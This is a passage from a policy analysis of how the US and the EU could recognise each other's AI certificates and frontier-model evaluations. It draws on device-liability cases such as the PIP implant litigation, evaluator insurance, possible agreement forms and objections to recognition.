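In 2010 French inspectors found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants. The company went bankrupt, so patients sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified its quality system. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. It never examined the company's purchase records or had an implant tested.

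In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might break the rules. The Court also held that their work is meant to protect patients, but left national law to decide when they owe damages.

National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Elisabeth Schmitt's claim a few months later because nothing showed that TÜV had missed a warning sign. In 2020 the same court ruled in a health insurer's case that a notified body can owe damages if it culpably breaches its duties, and sent the case back for a new hearing. The Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. EU device law has since made unannounced audits compulsory.

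American courts have also allowed such claims. In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), a federal court let a man injured by an exploding extinguisher sue UL, which had approved the extinguisher's design. Two years later, in *Hanberry v. Hearst*, a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the magazine publisher whose seal of approval had persuaded her to buy them.

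Government testers are much safer from lawsuits than private ones. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court held that victims could not sue the government over its aviation regulator's certification of an airliner that later caught fire in flight. If CAISI and a private evaluator both tested a model carelessly, a victim could at least try to sue the private evaluator.

### An injury in Seville

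Suppose the Boston company's scan-reading software goes on sale in Spain under a US-EU agreement that covers both device law and the AI Act, with a European certificate issued by a certifier in Illinois. In 2030 the software misses a tumour on a woman's scan at a hospital in Seville, and the cancer has spread by the time a doctor finds it. Suppose also that Spain has put the new directive into its law.

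| Whom she can sue | What she must show | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The Boston company | A defect that caused the harm | The company has the training data, test results and technical file |
| Its importer or authorised representative in the EU | The same | The representative should have a copy of the technical file |
| The hospital | Poor care, under Spanish medical law | The hospital has the scans, her records and some of the logs |
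| The Illinois certifier | Carelessness that contributed to the harm | The certifier has its audit file |

Because the harm happened in Spain, Spanish courts can hear all four claims, and they would normally apply Spanish law. The woman's best claim is against the importer or representative. She doesn't have to prove that either was careless, and she can enforce a Spanish judgment anywhere in the EU. The importer or representative can then try to recover the money from the Boston company.

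Her claim against the certifier is the hardest. The directive's disclosure rules and presumptions don't apply to the certifier, so she would need help from an American court to get the audit file. A federal statute lets judges order people in their district to hand over evidence for a foreign lawsuit. If she won in Spain, she would still have to ask a court in Illinois to enforce the judgment. The certifier could argue there that Spanish courts had no authority over it, unless it had accepted their jurisdiction in advance.

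An injured person has three years to sue from the time they know of the harm, the defect and who is to blame. The AI Act requires companies to keep a system's logs for at least six months, so some evidence may be gone by the time they sue.

She could also sue the company in Massachusetts in the hope of a larger award. The FDA's clearance would not block her claim, but the judge might dismiss it in favour of a court abroad. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), the Supreme Court approved the dismissal of a case about a plane crash in Scotland, even though Scottish law was less favourable to the victims' families.

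A victim in Europe could enforce a judgment more easily against a European notified body than against an American one, but most victims would rather sue the manufacturer. The difference would matter most if the manufacturer had gone bankrupt, as the French breast implant maker PIP did.

### Insurance for evaluators

A right to sue is worth little if the defendant can't pay. PIP's liability insurance covered only harm in France. A German patient argued that this limit discriminated against her. In *RB v TÜV Rheinland and Allianz* (2020), the EU Court of Justice held that the EU's ban on discrimination by nationality did not apply to the limit, and EU law did not then require device makers to have liability insurance.

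The AI Act normally requires notified bodies to be insured, but European patients would face the same gap in coverage if an American body's policy excluded claims from abroad.

Evaluators of frontier models do not appear to face any similar requirement. Insurers have been asking governments to let them exclude AI risks from policies, according to Brundage and colleagues, who want governments to decide quickly. They also propose that government buyers require frontier developers to have explicit cover for AI risks. New state laws could raise insurers' costs. *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability Insurance Risk*, a legal alert, mentions a Michigan bill that would let children and their guardians seek punitive damages over chatbots.

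Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, without creating a gap in liability. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict. A small non-profit could not pay for the damage from a large cyberattack that its evaluation had failed to foresee, and might stop testing if it were liable. But if victims could not sue the non-profit, they might get nothing when the developer is bankrupt. Compulsory insurance up to a fixed amount would be a workable compromise, if insurers were willing to offer it.

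### Do different liability laws prevent recognition?

The 1998 agreement is evidence that the US and the EU would not have to harmonise their liability laws before accepting each other's certificates. Its telecoms annexes have worked since 2000 without harmonised liability laws, and the annexes that failed did so for other reasons. But phones rarely injure people, so the agreement is weak evidence about products that do.

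A traditional agreement avoids most of the liability problem because the importing country's safety rules and courts both still apply. Liability matters more when one side accepts the other's rules. For example, American carmakers certify their own cars, but US regulators can order recalls and juries can award large damages. If Europe accepted American car rules, it would get the lighter checks without the American lawsuits that help make up for them.

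If only one side gives certified systems legal protection, the two sides would also be accepting different things. If Ohio's bill passed and an agreement let German bodies verify AI systems for Ohio, a German body's approval would make it harder for people in Ohio to sue, while an Ohio verifier's approval could not limit a product liability claim in Germany. Ohio would be trusting a foreign body with its residents' legal rights as well as their safety. California's final wording avoids this because the court decides how much weight to give an audit.

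An evaluation of a frontier model can instead be used against the developer. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can often avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If an evaluator found the defect before release, its report would defeat that defence, and American lawyers could demand the same report before trial. Developers therefore have a reason to oppose sharing full reports between regulators, even if they have nothing to hide from the regulators.

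## Forms an agreement on AI could take

Developers' reluctance to let regulators share full reports would affect even the least demanding agreement on AI. More demanding forms would also require regulators to give up some of their own checks. Neither the US nor the EU appears to have drafted any of the six forms in the table for AI, so the legal bases are inferred from existing law.

| Form | Certificates: who would sign, and on what basis | Evaluations: who would sign, and on what basis | Closest earlier case |
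|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports and testing jointly | The FDA and EU authorities, through confidentiality arrangements | CAISI and the AI Office, by memorandum | Joint British and American model tests |
| Common accreditation | Accreditors, by private agreement | NIST and the AI Office, by adopting the same criteria | The accreditors' worldwide network |
| Choosing to rely on the other side's results | Nobody; regulators would use existing powers, which are narrow in the EU | Nobody; the AI Office decides when to run its own tests | The FDA's use of European inspection reports |
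| AI annex to the 1998 agreement | The US government and the EU, under Article 39 of the AI Act | The same parties, but no article of the Act provides for it | The telecoms annex |
| Enhanced agreement on shared standards | The same parties, by treaty | The same parties, once both have binding rules | Ship equipment |
| Full equivalence of rules | The same parties, after new EU legislation | The same parties, after new legislation on both sides | The 2025 pledge on car standards |

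### Sharing reports and testing jointly

A memorandum between CAISI and the AI Office would let each learn things about frontier models that it can't find out alone. The AI Office can make developers report serious incidents, while CAISI sees some models before release. But Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information only with foreign "regulatory authorities" that have agreed to protect it. CAISI isn't a regulator, so it may not qualify. CAISI would probably also need each developer's consent to share confidential information with the AI Office, or a law like the one that let the FDA share trade secrets.

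The two sides also need a forum for negotiations. *How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trade and Technology Council is inactive. The Commission said in April 2026 that it was discussing a new dialogue on digital technologies with the US.

Publishing findings avoids the secrecy problem. On 9 November 2026, six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and results. France, the Netherlands, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the first list of signatories included neither the US government nor the Commission. The French safety group CeSIA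 said the call lacked teeth (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The criticism is fair for regulators, who often need the sensitive findings.

Chinese researchers want something similar. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, proposes coordinated evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". One of the paper's three leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also chairs the scientific panel that supports the AI Office.

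Regulators will have little to share about high-risk systems until the EU's rules start to apply in December 2027. After that, the FDA and European device authorities could warn each other about AI devices that fail after sale, as they were meant to under the 1998 device annex. Both would gain, because many makers sell the same software in both markets.

### Accrediting evaluators together

Accreditors could extend their existing arrangements to bodies that certify high-risk AI systems. An American certifier accredited to the same standard as a European one would have less to prove if the governments later recognised it. Until then its certificates would have no legal force in the EU, so the immediate gain would be small. The accreditors would also need finished European standards to assess against, most of which are late.

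For frontier models, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after scandals in which paid auditors had approved false accounts. The government would have the final say on the new body's standards. In a transatlantic version, NIST and the AI Office would approve the same standards, so a developer could hire one evaluator for both markets and a small evaluator would need to qualify only once. The governments would first need to run proficiency tests on the evaluators.

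### Choosing to rely on the other side's results

The AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model but doesn't require it to, so the office can decide that an American report is enough. It could publish its conditions in advance. For example, it could require that CAISI tested the version on sale in Europe, supplied the full logs and disclosed any instructions from the Commerce Department about the result. It could also stop relying on a report once the developer changed the model substantially.

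The EU's AI Office could use evaluation results from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and CAISI could use European results. Each would draw its own conclusions from the other's reports, as the FDA does with European drug inspections. The AI Office would save staff time, and developers would avoid some repeated testing. Without a treaty, either side could stop at any time, which makes the arrangement easier for a cautious regulator to try but less useful to a company planning a release.

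The EU has much less freedom with certificates. Where the AI Act requires assessment by a notified body, the Commission has no general power to accept an FDA clearance instead. American regulators have more room. The FDA could, for instance, ask the auditors in its single audit programme to cover AI quality systems, then use their findings in place of some of its own inspections. The EU is only an observer in that programme, so a European maker would still need an audit by its notified body.

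### An AI annex to the 1998 agreement

An annex would let American bodies designated by NIST certify high-risk AI systems to EU rules. American certifiers would gain business, American exporters might wait less for certification, and the EU would gain assessors, but European exporters would gain almost nothing.

The electrical safety annex failed because OSHA had to accept foreign laboratories and did not want to. A one-way AI annex would avoid this problem, because only the EU would have to accept anything from the other side, and Article 39 already provides for that.

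The annex would need finished European standards and NIST staff who can judge AI auditors. It would also need a clause like the one in the telecoms annex, under which new rules apply automatically. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, before its high-risk rules had even started, and the boats annex stopped working after a similar change in EU law. A trial limited to biometric systems, which have no notified bodies yet, would be a sensible start.

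An annex on evaluations would add less. Developers can already hire American evaluators under the Code of Practice, and the AI Office can appoint outside experts by contract. A treaty could also promise that US export controls would not block those experts' work, but American security officials would be very reluctant to agree to that.

### Shared international standards

An enhanced agreement needs binding rules on both sides. For high-risk AI, medical devices are the best candidate, because the FDA and the EU already base their factory rules for them on ISO 13485. If they also adopted the same international standards for the data and testing behind AI devices, one assessment could serve both markets, which would benefit exporters on both sides. But the FDA would have to let someone else's assessment replace its own product review, which it refused to do in 1998. Europe's separate quality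 management standard for AI is another obstacle.

Faveri and colleagues, whose work Google's charity funded, use the term "regulatory interoperability" for deliberate overlap between countries' rules, such as two governments writing the same standard into law. Their plan for governments starts with early standards and pilot projects, then builds verification systems, and reaches cross-border integration in years four and five. That timetable is plausible for devices but would be slow for frontier models, which may change several times before the first pilot ends.

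The US has no federal rule on evaluations that a shared standard could replace. The two governments could still agree on what an evaluation report must contain, building on guidance from the international network to which CAISI and the AI Office belong. To go further, both sides would need binding rules. The ship equipment agreement worked because the International Maritime Organisation had already written the rules, and frontier AI has no such organisation.

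### Equivalent rules and proposals for an international body

Full equivalence would let a company that follows American law sell in Europe without meeting the EU's requirements. For high-risk systems, the US has no general law comparable to the AI Act. For frontier models, full equivalence would exempt a company that had completed the American process from the EU's evaluation duties. But the American framework is voluntary, secret and apparently limited to cyberattacks, so the EU could not show that it protects Europeans equally well. A future federal law with public requirements could change that. American developers would gain the most, and the US would probably have to promise that European developers faced no further state or federal tests.

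An international agency could judge equivalence instead of the two governments. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would begin by running evaluations and later monitor national AI rules. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced AI chips, which would give governments a strong reason to take part.

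Belfield assumed that progress would keep depending on ever larger training runs, and accepted that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms mattered more. An agency that watched only the largest runs could then miss capable models trained with less computing power.

The EU has backed a less detailed idea. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). At the time, the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). António Costa, president of the European Council, wanted the UN to have a "central role" in global AI standards (The Brussels Times, *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts*, 2026).

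Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board. The country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed an AI safety organisation with the G7 countries, which include the US (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). On 3 December Solomon told reporters that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

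The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired from 2011 to 2018. Financial regulators use that board to coordinate and review each other's rules, but its decisions don't bind them. If the AI board worked the same way, the AI Office could learn from its reviews whether CAISI's methods were sound, and would still decide whether to rely on them. That would suit governments that dislike international regulators, but it would do little to advance recognition between the US and the EU unless the US took part.

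### What the EU has agreed with other countries

The EU doesn't appear to have promised to accept any other country's AI certificates or evaluations. Blablová and colleagues list EU digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada, a Trade and Technology Council with India, and negotiations with the United Arab Emirates that include AI. These are arrangements for cooperation. The Commission's 2024 arrangement with Singapore covers joint testing of AI models but does not appear to oblige either side to accept the other's results.

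Canada is the EU's most likely first partner for such an agreement. Canada and the EU signed two memoranda in December 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025). One refers to "future mutual recognition" of digital credentials, such as electronic proof of identity, while the one on AI concerns its adoption by industry.

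Canada and the EU finished negotiating a digital trade agreement in October 2026, and Carney said Canada was working towards becoming the EU's first "associate member", according to Xinhua's *Canada-EU summit closes with launch of "Alliance for the Future"* (2026). In the European Council's *Canada and the European Union Building Together an Alliance for the Future* (2026), the leaders also said they aimed to bring their standards closer through CETA, their existing trade agreement. CETA already has a protocol on accepting each other's test results for goods such as toys and machinery, and they could add AI to it.

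Canada has no general AI law either, since its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when Parliament was prorogued, so it has no general AI certificate to offer the EU. If the EU still let Canadian bodies certify high-risk systems, American negotiators could cite the deal as evidence that the EU does not insist on equivalent access in return.

### Objections to recognition

The lighter forms of recognition leave a regulator's legal powers intact, since it can still reject a foreign result, although some critics fear a loss of control. The greater danger is that the regulator loses the staff and skill to judge when to reject one. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found most better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation, so many regulators already have limited evaluation skills. Foreign help can also end suddenly, as access to Anthropic's models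 did in June 2026. The AI Office could reduce both risks by repeating a sample of the American tests itself, though this would take up some of the time saved by recognition.

Companies might also shop for the most lenient evaluator. They can already do this to some extent within the EU, where they may choose a notified body in any member state, and American bodies would add to the choice. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties to developers, work under standard contracts, and be paid in ways that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Those measures would help, but the surest remedy is for the regulator to choose the evaluator. This is practical for the few companies that build frontier models but much harder for thousands of makers of high-risk systems.

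Recognition could also let a danger that one evaluator misses go undetected in both the US and the EU. Suppose each of two evaluators has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If the EU relies on the American test alone, the chance is 20%. A second test would not lower that chance if both evaluators used the same tasks and made the same mistakes. Common methods therefore make results easier to compare but a second test less useful.

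This is a strong argument against relying on a single test of the most dangerous abilities. The two sides could agree on how to report and grade results but keep separate, private sets of tasks. They could also agree that both governments would act at once if either evaluator found a dangerous ability, but that a finding of safety would count abroad only after a further check. Developers would object that this doubles their exposure to false alarms, and they would need a quick way to challenge a faulty test.

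The objection with the most evidence is that trade pressure could weaken safety rules. In 2025 the US and the EU announced their intention to recognise each other's car standards before their regulators had published any method for comparing them. CAISI is instructed to guard against burdensome foreign regulation. To limit this pressure, regulators could write and control the technical parts of an AI agreement, as the FDA did for drug inspections, and keep the agreement out of tariff talks. That would be easiest for the forms of agreement that need no treaty. An AI annex would need approval from EU governments, which would have good reason to ask for something for their exporters in return, making safety part of a trade bargain again.
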